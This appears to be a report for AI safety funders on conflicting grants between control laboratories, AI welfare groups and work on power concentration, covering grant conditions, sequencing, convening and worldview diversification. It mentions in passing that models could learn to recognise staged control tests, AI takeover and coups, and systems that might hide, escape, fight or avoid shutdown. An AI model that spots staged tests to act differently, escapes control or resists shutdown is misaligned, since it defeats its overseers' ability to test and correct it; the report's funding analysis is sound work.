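The best-known case of a safety funder taking a role in governance is Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), a grant of $30m over three years. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI was really getting the funder's endorsement. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed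 the matter with him says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is difficult to establish how much difference any board member makes. A funder that took a board seat to prevent harm to another grantee would have the same trouble knowing whether it was working.

### A welfare precaution for control experiments

A funder that supports both control and welfare research could give the control laboratory the following condition:

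> The laboratory will deceive a model in a test only if it has written down why an honest test would not answer the question. Before the session ends, it will tell the model that the situation was staged. It will keep a log of every such test and show the funder a random sample on request.

Psychologists who deceive volunteers normally explain the deception afterwards, and this condition is based on that practice. It creates little extra work, because the laboratory can justify a series of similar tests at once and send the explanation automatically. A more serious risk is that records of the explanations could get into the training data of future models, which might then learn to recognise staged tests. The laboratory would therefore have to store its logs carefully and might not be able to publish them.

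The funder could check compliance fairly easily by reading a random sample of the logs. If the laboratory runs 1,000 tests and leaves out the explanation in 5% of them, a sample of 50 logs has a better than 90% chance of including at least one omission. If the laboratory leaves it out in only 1% of tests, the chance falls to about 40%, but a lapse that rare also matters less. The funder would find it much harder to detect tests that the laboratory never logged, or to judge whether an honest test would have been useless.

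The laboratory would keep most of its independence, because it would still decide which tests to run. It would lose much more if a welfare group had to approve each test. As a compromise, an ethics committee could review the plans once, at the start. AISI already asks applicants to mention any ethics approval they need, so that funders can decide whether a project may begin before the approval arrives.

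Whether the condition helps depends mainly on what the welfare group wants. If the group would accept explained deception, it may stop campaigning for a ban, which would nearly end the conflict. If it wants a complete ban, the condition burdens the laboratory without reducing the conflict. With the earlier numbers, the pair would then be worth 9 + 8 − 12 = 5, less than without the condition. The funder should ask the welfare group what it wants before writing the condition. The precaution might still be worth having for the models' own sake.

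### A limit on exclusive use

Another condition could address the worry that control methods give more power to whoever holds an AI system:

> The laboratory will not give anyone an exclusive right to use methods it develops with this grant. If it gives a method to an AI company, it will offer the method to independent auditors within 90 days, unless it explains to the funder in writing why this would be dangerous.

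A grant condition requiring tools to be shared more widely would mainly benefit auditors who look for secret loyalties, since they could use the same tools as the company they are auditing. It would not help a whistleblower programme, and might hurt it if wider sharing helped more companies build obedient systems.

Requiring a laboratory to offer its methods to outsiders would hinder its work more if it relies heavily on companies' cooperation. A company might refuse to let researchers test its unreleased models on those terms. The requirement would do very little to hinder a laboratory that works only with publicly available models.

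The funder could only partly verify compliance. It could ask to see the laboratory's contracts and check whether auditors had received an offer. It couldn't monitor what a researcher explains to a company over the phone, or what she takes with her when she goes to work there. The exception for danger is also easy to abuse, but without it the condition could force the laboratory to spread something harmful.

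The limit would not affect what the laboratory studies or concludes, so it restricts the laboratory's independence fairly mildly. It is also close to existing practice, given the AI Safety Fund's preference for open licences and DSIT's non-exclusive licence. But DSIT's licence goes to a government, which then decides who else can use the results. If the worry is that a state may gain too much power, it would be better to give the right directly to several independent auditors.

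### US law on lobbying

A funder might prefer to put the condition on the welfare group, for example by asking it to support an exemption for safety tests in any bill on deceiving AI models. In the United States, this could expose a private foundation to a penalty tax under section 4945 of the federal tax code, which applies to spending on lobbying, including grants earmarked for it. An agreement that the grantee will use the money to lobby for the exemption would probably count as earmarking.

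A private foundation can give general support to a public charity that lobbies, provided there is no agreement to use the money for lobbying. It can also support a specific project that includes some lobbying, if its grant is no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget. For example, if a project costs $500,000 and $100,000 of that is for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000. The foundation can forbid the charity to lobby with its grant, but the grant could still free up other donors' money for lobbying.

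These rules cover attempts to influence legislation, but generally not attempts to persuade a company to change its own practices, so a foundation could ask a welfare group to exempt safety tests from the demands it makes of AI companies. DSIT's ban on lobbying is broader because it also covers attempts to influence regulators. Recipients may still answer public consultations and give evidence to parliamentary committees.

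The penalty tax also applies only to private foundations. It wouldn't apply to Tallinn's own money when he gives it through SFC, and Coefficient Giving can use its social welfare organisation for grants that involve a lot of lobbying. A legal condition can still be unwise. If a funder tells a welfare group what to ask for in a bill, lawmakers may reasonably wonder whether they are hearing from the group or from its funder. The group would then be less useful to its own cause, so the condition would reduce v(B) as well as the conflict.

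## Does it help to fund one project before the other?

One way to sequence grants is to pay one in stages and decide between payments whether to continue. This helps when the funder doesn't yet know how badly two grants conflict. Another is to finish a protective project before starting the work it protects against, which helps when the order changes how much damage one grant does to the other.

### Paying in stages

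Suppose a funder already supports a control laboratory worth 10 and is considering a welfare campaign worth 8. There is a 50% chance that the campaign will accept staged tests (i = 0) and a 50% chance that it will demand a complete ban (i = −12). If the funder commits to the whole campaign now, the expected value of the pair is

0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 6 = 12

The funder could instead pay the group to write its proposal, read it, and only then decide whether to pay for the campaign. If the proposal is a ban, the funder stops and keeps the 10 from the laboratory:

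0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 10 = 14

Staging is therefore worth up to 2, before subtracting for extra reports and lost time. Staging may also lead the group to write what the funder wants to read, because the group knows its second payment depends on what it proposes.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a similar argument about whole technologies. Introducing a technology slowly gives people time to learn how harmful it is and to reduce the harm, which may be harder to do once the technology is widely used. The paper favours limits that adapt as evidence arrives. For a grantmaker, that would mean making a small first payment and basing later ones on what it has learned.

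Funders already have good opportunities to check whether a conflict between projects has become worse. Coefficient Giving investigates again before it renews a grant, DSIT pays in arrears, and SFF's Speculation Grants come before its main decision.

### Protective work first

The idea of putting protective work first goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it differential technological development in 2002. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes his original definition, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

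*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) proposes that governments, companies and philanthropic funders consider together all the technologies they influence and decide which should come first. This requires that somebody can foresee what the technologies will do and that somebody can change when they arrive. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible. A peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps the argument under a new name.

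*Differential Technology Development* describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify a dangerous technology, defensive technologies limit its damage without changing it, and substitutes do the same job with less risk. All three have rough equivalents among AI safety grants. Training a model to refuse to help with a coup modifies the model, a whistleblower programme limits the damage, and a way to test models without deceiving them could replace staged tests.

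Sandberg also concludes that safety measures often achieve little if people add them late, which is a reason to start early. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. The military resented the locks, took many years to adopt them fully, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can reliably say which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but it may make a country more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying, because it could help with other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree, and he worries that funders are already relying on such uncertain judgments. He recommends that several independent people regularly reassess whether a line of work is protective. This is hard to judge for control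 and welfare, since researchers in each field could reasonably say that theirs is the protective one.

### What a delay may cost

Take the control laboratory as project A and the whistleblower programme as project B, with the earlier values of 10, 8 and −12, so that running both at once yields 6. Suppose that B goes first and wins legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty on companies to let outside inspectors in. Obedient systems may still replace some employees later, but the public will depend less on those employees, so i shrinks to −2. If d is the value lost by starting A late, the pair yields

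10 + 8 − 2 − d = 16 − d

Waiting to fund B beats funding A alone only while the delay cost d is below 6, and it beats funding both at once while d is below 10. If d is 7, for example, waiting yields 9, which is better than funding both at once but worse than funding A alone.

The funder should also work out what would happen in the opposite order. If A went first, i might stay at −12, or the whistleblower programme might have nobody useful left to protect. For other pairs, either order might reduce the conflict. A welfare group could agree on rules for staged tests before a laboratory runs them, or the laboratory could finish its tests before the group campaigns for a ban.

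### Should welfare work wait for control?

Oscar Delaney sets out the case for securing safety first in *Is AI welfare work puntable*, although he ends up disagreeing with it. People would first try to "solve alignment, prevent AI takeover, and avoid a bad lock-in", where lock-in means some group's values or rules become more or less permanent. Superintelligent AI systems would then study welfare. They could do the equivalent of millions of years of human research in months or years, and they would have more kinds of AI to examine. Today's systems are also very few compared with those that might exist later. Carl Shulman's point that an AI takeover could be worse for AI systems as well as humans also supports this case.

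Delaney objects that the careful period of reflection may never come. A small group or an AI system could seize power and lock in its views first, or many groups could settle space with whatever views they held at the start. He thinks the chance of wise reflection later makes welfare work now a few times less valuable, but not hundreds of times less. Precautions may also become more expensive for companies the longer they wait, as AI earns more money, and earlier moral movements took decades or centuries to succeed. Robert Long, whom Delaney quotes, describes welfare work as "doing our homework and preparing ahead" of a chaotic period.

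The harm might also start during the wait. Adrià Moret argues in *AI Welfare Risks* that there is a realistic possibility that near-term AI systems will have welfare under all the major theories of well-being.

But rules that become fixed early can be bad. Delaney accepts this, since people know so little about AI welfare. In *Open strategic questions for digital minds*, Lucius Caviola sees serious long-run risks both in attributing moral status to AI systems that lack it and in denying it to systems that have it. He would look for actions that help if AI systems matter morally, do no harm if they don't, and are compatible with human welfare.

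A funder doesn't have to put one whole field ahead of the other. Delaney would leave most of the hard technical and philosophical work until advanced AI can help. He would start with strategy, building up the field, and modest policies such as letting AI systems leave conversations, and he advises against controversial steps such as writing AI rights into law. This early work would hardly affect staged tests, so it could run alongside control research. He makes an exception for technical work on what AI systems prefer, because a system whose preferences are mostly satisfied has less reason to attempt a takeover. Long argues similarly in *Understand, align, cooperate* that a partly aligned system that sees no way to cooperate with people may decide it has to hide, escape or fight, and that people may then respond with harsher control. Small early precautions therefore seem easier to justify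 than making all welfare work wait. But a campaign to ban every kind of deception could reasonably wait until researchers have other ways to test models.

### Should checks on power come before control?

In Forethought's report on coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write that safeguards "must be in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully assist with coups". One reason they give is that a leader on the way to seizing power might abolish many safeguards, but couldn't single-handedly abolish government oversight and would find it harder to remove measures that already worked well. They also argue that powerful people have good reason to accept limits before anyone knows who will end up with the most power. A company that already has mature control methods and a large lead would presumably be less willing to accept them.

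*Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* adds that far too few people work on preventing extreme concentrations of power. How urgent the checks are depends partly on how bad a human takeover would be. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson notes that developers can choose an AI system's training data and monitor its behaviour more easily than a person's, although a successful AI takeover would suggest that these efforts had failed. If a human takeover could be as bad as an AI takeover, or worse, a funder has less reason to rush out control methods before the checks.

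However, some of the best checks work only if AI systems behave as intended, so these checks depend on control research. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson suggests giving work to AI systems that follow the law and company rules, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. He wants these systems in place before progress becomes very fast.

Other writers worry about what happens without strong central control. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that broad access to powerful AI "is unlikely to remain stable", because people could use it to build better AI and new weapons. A commenter on *The alignment trap AI safety as path to power* shares the fear that controllable AI would empower the most power-hungry people, but thinks many of the alternatives are worse.

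These objections apply mainly to checks that spread powerful AI more widely. They hardly apply to whistleblower laws or outside oversight, which also don't need any new control method. A funder could fund those first, and support audits for secret loyalties and control research together, since they help each other.

### Other funders and idle teams

A funder that postpones a project can't make anyone else postpone it. In 1996 Congress banned federal research that creates or destroys human embryos. As Sandberg recounts, private donors kept paying for the research, and states later provided money to keep it from moving abroad. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise warns that slowing risky technologies may take more coordination than people can achieve.

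In the example, suppose the delay costs 2 and there is a chance w that another funder pays for the laboratory immediately. The two projects then run at the same time and yield 6. The expected value of waiting is

6w + 14(1 − w) = 14 − 8w

which is above the 10 from funding the laboratory alone only if w is less than one half. A funder should therefore ask the others before it decides to wait.

Speeding up the protective project requires much less agreement. Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage here, because one willing funder is enough even if all the others wrongly refuse. *d/acc* (2025) also emphasises speeding things up. It describes the philosophy of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which is to accelerate technology while favouring the kinds that help people defend themselves. If paying more would get the whistleblower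 project finished in one year instead of two, a funder may not need to hold the laboratory back for long.

The laboratory may also not survive the wait. Researchers without a grant find other jobs, and a later grant can't easily bring the same team back together. Let q be the chance that the team is still available. If it isn't, the funder has only the 8 from the whistleblower programme. With a delay cost of 2, the expected value is

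14q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + 6q

so waiting beats funding the laboratory alone only if q is above one third. If the delay costs 4, q has to be above one half. A small grant for preparatory work could keep the team together. Raising q from 40% to 90% would add 3 to the expected value when the delay costs 2, so the grant would be worth making if it cost less than that. The laboratory could even continue its research in full and delay only the release of its methods to AI companies, which would probably cost less than stopping work.

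### How much time is left

Waiting loses more value if powerful AI may arrive soon, because a safety project that finishes too late may be worth nothing. In a rough model, the laboratory's value falls evenly from 10 today to zero on the day such AI arrives. A delay of 60% of the remaining time then lowers that value by 6, the largest loss the funder can accept in the example.

Forecasts of how long that is vary widely. In July 2026, the list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Metaculus, a forecasting site, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median year of 2050 for experts, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

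| Forecast | Date | Longest delay worth accepting from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Just over 1 year |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | About 3½ years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2050 | About 14 years |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The Institute uses a demanding one, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so a funder probably shouldn't plan around the full 14 years.

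Protective work can easily take longer than the shorter delays allow. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates that about twenty years normally passed between a scientific discovery and the technologies based on it. A funder is unlikely to get that much warning with control methods. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that some software changes can take effect quickly, while testing, standards and institutional change may take longer. It adds that this mismatch doesn't prove that safeguards are inadequate, because existing rules may already cover the new behaviour.

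If whistleblower protection needs five years and general AI is six years away, the loss from making the laboratory wait for it would be more than 8 in the rough model. The funder would do better to start both at once and try to finish the protection sooner. Protection that comes late may still be worth something, since Sandbrink and his co-authors thought their approach could be useful even when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

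### Nearby examples

There appears to be no documented case of an AI safety funder delaying one agenda for the sake of another. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because funders seldom announce what they postpone.

Some funders have thought about timing. Matt Clancy, who ran Open Philanthropy's innovation policy programme, discussed with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours whether speeding up science is worthwhile given the dangers it may create. That question is about the pace of science in general, not the order of two safety grants. According to another 80,000 Hours interview, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay, but it supports defensive technology without delaying anything else.

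NanoNext, a Dutch nanotechnology programme, avoided having to choose which work to fund first. Rathenau Instituut's *Do not only apply precaution afterwards* cites it as a programme that included critical counter-research. An AI safety funder could do the same by setting aside part of a large control grant for independent researchers to study how the control methods might concentrate power. They could start on the same day as the laboratory.

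## What happens when a funder brings opposed grantees together?

Convening means bringing together grantees whose work may conflict so they can talk, usually with a moderator and at the funder's expense. A funder can learn from the meeting why two groups disagree and what each might be willing to change, but the groups seldom persuade each other. Panels such as SFF's Recommenders also discuss conflicts, but the applicants aren't there to explain their plans.

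### What the meeting is for

A funder may bring opposed grantees together to find the source of their disagreement. A control laboratory and a welfare group might disagree about whether today's models have interests, whether honest tests could replace staged ones, or how much risk of wronging a model is acceptable. The meeting succeeds if each side can describe the other's position in words the other accepts and can name an observation that would change its own mind.

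Another purpose is for the grantees to agree on limits to each other's work. The laboratory might promise to tell models afterwards that a test was staged, and the welfare group might exempt such tests from its campaign. Success would be a written agreement that both sides still follow a year later, with a way for somebody to check that they do.

This could also make a grant condition worth imposing when it otherwise wouldn't be. In the earlier example, the condition was worthwhile only if the laboratory was more than two-thirds likely to comply. If the laboratory helped write the condition, that chance might rise from 60% to 80%. The value of the pair would then rise from 9.6 to 10.8, compared with 10 for the laboratory alone.

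The most ambitious reason to bring opposed grantees together is to have them work on a joint project. The project succeeds if both sides accept the result, even when one of them dislikes it. A report that everyone signs because it avoids the dispute would be a failure.

The funder should choose the meeting's purpose before sending invitations, because the purpose determines whom to invite. If the aim is to find the source of a disagreement, the funder needs people who hold the opposing views strongly and can explain them. If the aim is to agree on limits, it needs people with the authority to bind their organisations.

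### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The best-documented attempt in AI safety was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, under rules both sides accept in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, with money from Open Philanthropy, to look for the source of the participants' disagreement.

The institute had already tried something similar on a larger scale. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent forecasting records) discussed threats to humanity for four months. Neither group changed the other's views much. Some critics suspected that the participants had not engaged enough with the arguments, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more support.

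*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute chose two groups of eleven. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament, where they had given good reasons for putting the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. For the "concerned" group, the institute wanted people likely to put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

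The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute paid them by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would most change their estimates. Moderators joined about 35 calls and stepped in on the forum when a discussion became combative.

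Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and developed four questions that took about an hour each.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

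| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how policymakers or the public had responded to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were beginning to talk about regulation.

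### The cruxes

The table shows five of the questions, all about events by 2030. For each group, it gives the median estimate of the probability of the event, then of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't. The medians may come from different people, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | If yes | If no | Sceptics: chance | If yes | If no |
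|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
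| Experts chosen by the concerned group see a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The question about METR did the most to bring the groups together. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting both its short and long versions. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. Concerned participants would worry somewhat less if years passed without such a demonstration.

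But the expected effect is small. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants they call Blake and Yael, who start 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR finds the dangerous abilities, their estimates will be 30.3 points apart, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it doesn't, they will be 19.2 points apart. Combining their forecasts gives the discovery a chance of about 22%, so the expected gap is

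0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

That is a reduction of about 5%. The answer to any single question about the next few years was unlikely to settle a dispute about the rest of the century.

Each group would also learn the most from people on its own side changing their minds, sceptics from superforecasters and concerned participants from alignment researchers. Sceptics wouldn't change their estimates at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. A funder that hopes a respected figure from one camp will persuade the other may therefore be disappointed.

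### Why a meeting can help without changing minds

A funder needs to know which work would be useful to both groups, and may not need them to agree on a probability. Judging by the METR question, tests for dangerous abilities may be useful to both, since each side said it would learn something from them. The two sides also mostly agreed that they would learn little about the risk from economic growth over the next few years.

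Some large differences in estimates may not matter for policy. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. One sceptic thought even a 1% chance was far too high and warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance. Someone with that view could support the same grant as someone who puts the chance at 25%.

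The groups also disagreed less about the long term. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. A funder could use this to decide which grants to hurry, and which would still be worth making if the sceptics are right.

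When two grants undercut each other, whether the grantees change their plans matters more than whether they change their beliefs. If they meet and learn that the welfare group objects only to deception that nobody explains to the model afterwards, and that the laboratory is happy to explain it, most of the conflict disappears even if nobody has changed their mind about whether models have interests.

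However, people can easily overestimate how well opponents understand each other. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from a survey that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out an important argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The concerned group had put this argument first in its own list. A moderator could catch such omissions by asking each side to correct the other's summary before the discussion moves on.

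A full adversarial collaboration is expensive. If the median hours were typical, the participants in this one spent about 1,200 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would be $120,000 before paying any moderators, or more than three average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. *Why They Disagree* (2025) offers a cheaper way to map public arguments. It uses an algorithm to compare what optimists and pessimists about AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast, and reaches a similar conclusion, that they disagree mainly about causes and forecasts. But a funder can't learn from podcasts what a grantee is privately planning for next year. For a single pair of grants, four moderated calls would probably be a better start than either method.

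### Whose predictions held up?

Most of the study's questions don't resolve until 2030, and a search found no scoring of its cruxes so far. The nearest evidence comes from the earlier tournament. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of that tournament's 172 questions, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

Both sides underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than domain experts. Across four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and domain experts 24.6%. One measure was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

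The follow-up as a whole doesn't show that the concerned group was right. Experts made larger errors than superforecasters on climate technology. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. People's accuracy had essentially no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

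The scores also can't be used to compare the two groups of eleven directly, because the institute recruited the concerned participants separately. But they weaken a claim made in the comments on the 2023 study, that an argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. Those records came mostly from questions about geopolitics over a couple of years, and superforecasters still badly underestimated AI.

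### The Curve

The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, brings together a much wider range of opponents. According to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025), the first conference in 2024 drew 220 people and helped inspire the institute, which now runs the event. About 350 people came in October 2025. Second Thoughts' *What I Saw Around The Curve*, a guest post by Eli Pariser, describes a mix of AI company leaders, safety activists, lobbyists, journalists and civil society leaders. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists guests as different as OpenAI's head of mission alignment, a contributor to the right-wing programme War Room and a labour researcher from Berkeley.

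The institute seeks sponsors for the conference, and on its sponsorship page it tells them they will meet researchers, officials and others, including grantmakers. Guests may be talking to people who could fund them later, so they have a reason to be agreeable or interesting.

Participants report mostly personal outcomes. After the 2025 event, the organisers asked some of them for their impressions, and Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* says they had gained valuable insights and relationships that nobody could have predicted. A few people's comments, chosen by the organisers, are weak evidence about the whole event. Leicht, in *A Coalition For The Future*, saw possibilities for cooperation at the conference but stressed that the cooperative spirit needed to extend beyond it.

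A funder could still benefit indirectly, because a welfare researcher who has met someone from a control laboratory can phone them before starting a campaign. But if the funder wants the two groups to agree on limits, it will have to arrange a smaller meeting with a specific proposal to discuss. The plan for the conference's third edition, on 2–4 October 2026, again centred on small groups and one-on-one conversations, which suit introductions better than negotiations.

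### When opponents produce something together

Some opponents have managed to write a joint statement. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI radically transforms the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues for much more gradual change. Writers from both sides set out what they agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), even though *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a "middle ground" between them is hard to find. A joint essay like this can help a funder find projects that both camps would value, but it doesn't bind anyone to change their work.

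Opponents in political psychology have carried out research together. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), supported by the US National Science Foundation and the Adversarial Collaboration Project, tested three competing hypotheses about how political ideology relates to people's willingness to update their beliefs on evidence. One was that people on the right are more rigid. The researchers registered their plans in advance and ran two studies with 6,181 people in total. Because both camps helped design the studies, it is harder for either to blame an unwelcome result on the method than if the other had run its own study.

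Scholars who have taken part in such projects view them with mixed but fairly positive feelings. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory, but often understood better when each theory applied. These are the participants' own accounts, and people who have spent years on a project may tend to think it was worthwhile.

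Joint projects can also drift away from what the participants disagree about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness. Every theory has to make a prediction about each experiment, so researchers may end up testing a side issue that all the theories can address. Some researchers will then make predictions they have little confidence in, and they will learn little if those predictions are wrong.

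A control laboratory and a welfare group could easily choose a joint project that doesn't address their disagreement. They might study whether models behave differently after being told that a test was staged, because each side can predict the result. But if the welfare group objects to the deception itself, the result won't affect its campaign. They would do better to look for honest tests that work as well as staged ones. Before the work starts, each side should write down how confident it is in its prediction and what it will do differently if the prediction is wrong.

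### Performing for the funder

Grantees who want another grant may pretend to agree because they think the funder would like it. In the 2023 study, Open Philanthropy paid for the project and recommended participants, and one of its experts answered the sceptics' questions. A sceptic who wanted to please the funder would presumably have raised their estimate, but the sceptics' median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The institute probably helped by paying for hours worked, whatever participants concluded, and publishing their comments under pseudonyms. Grantees whose salaries depend on the funder have more to lose than those participants did.

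A neutral host can run the meeting without the funder present, then send the funder a summary that both sides have approved. The funder should also promise in writing that each group will receive its next year of funding, whether or not they agree. The funder may then have to support conflicting work for another year, so it should make the promise only if it can accept that.

The host can test whether an agreement is real by asking each side separately to write down what it has promised to do. If the accounts differ, the two sides need to keep talking. Private statements before and after the meeting would also reveal whether a group privately accepts a compromise but exaggerates its objections because its other donors like a hard line.

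### Unequal groups

A small group may gradually adopt a larger one's priorities, especially if it comes to depend on a joint project for money. Just attending also takes up a larger share of the small group's time. Eighty hours over eight weeks is about 8% of the working time of a group with three staff, but less than 1% for a laboratory with thirty. The funder can pay for the small group's time and for an independent adviser, and keep its main grant separate from any joint project.

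Preparation can be unequal too. In the 2023 study, the institute gave only the sceptics a reading list on AI risk, which included essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and the sessions with outside experts were mainly for them. This was a reasonable response to the criticism that superforecasters hadn't understood the arguments, but it gave the sceptics more exposure to the concerned group's case than the concerned group had to theirs. A funder that convenes two grantees should let each choose the same amount of reading for the other.

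Any joint document should leave room for dissent, and either group should be able to withdraw without losing its existing grant. The funder also has to consider the groups that aren't there. If it invites only the most moderate welfare group, a deal on staged tests won't stop a stricter group from campaigning for a ban.

### Conflicts about values

Discussion can't settle every conflict. Rosenberg and colleagues found that some disagreements about AI came from more general differences, such as how far to trust a long theoretical argument or whether the world usually changes slowly. These are mostly disagreements about how to predict the future, so evidence may eventually help resolve them. Evidence may not settle a dispute over whether it is acceptable to deceive a being that has a small chance of being conscious, because two people could agree on the chance and still disagree about whether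 the deception is acceptable.

A moderator can find out early whether a dispute is about facts or values by asking each side to suppose that the other is right about all the facts. If the welfare group would accept staged tests once it knew that models had no interests, research on that question is worth discussing. If it thinks that deceiving AI systems is wrong anyway, perhaps because it teaches people to deceive each other, more evidence about models won't resolve the dispute. The moderator should then stop seeking agreement and ask what limits each side could accept.

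## When should a funder back both sides, and when should it refuse one?

A funder has good reason to back both sides of a disagreement when they work on different problems, because neither side then undoes the other's work. When two groups push the same decision in opposite directions, the funder should normally refuse at least one of them. The main exception is when it trusts the debate between them more than its own judgement.

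### The case for several worldviews

Coefficient Giving has long funded work that rests on conflicting beliefs. It calls this worldview diversification, putting significant money behind each of several worldviews it finds highly plausible. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving.

Karnofsky's main example compares malaria prevention with campaigns to get hens out of cages. At the time, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns could produce the equivalent of an extra year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a human's, and no good at all if chickens don't suffer in a way that matters morally.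 Karnofsky thinks the truth is unlikely to lie in the narrow range where the two are about equally good. This seems to be a reason for a funder to give all its money to whichever cause it guesses is better.

He gives two reasons for spreading the money anyway. Further reflection could change which worldview looks best, and extra money for one cause achieves less and less. For a cause such as AI risk, he roughly guesses that giving ten times as much would accomplish only twice as much. Suppose a funder has $100m and ten worldviews to choose from. A first $10m does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving $10m to each yields

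5 + 9 × 1 = 14

while putting the whole $100m behind the best one yields only 2 × 5 = 10.

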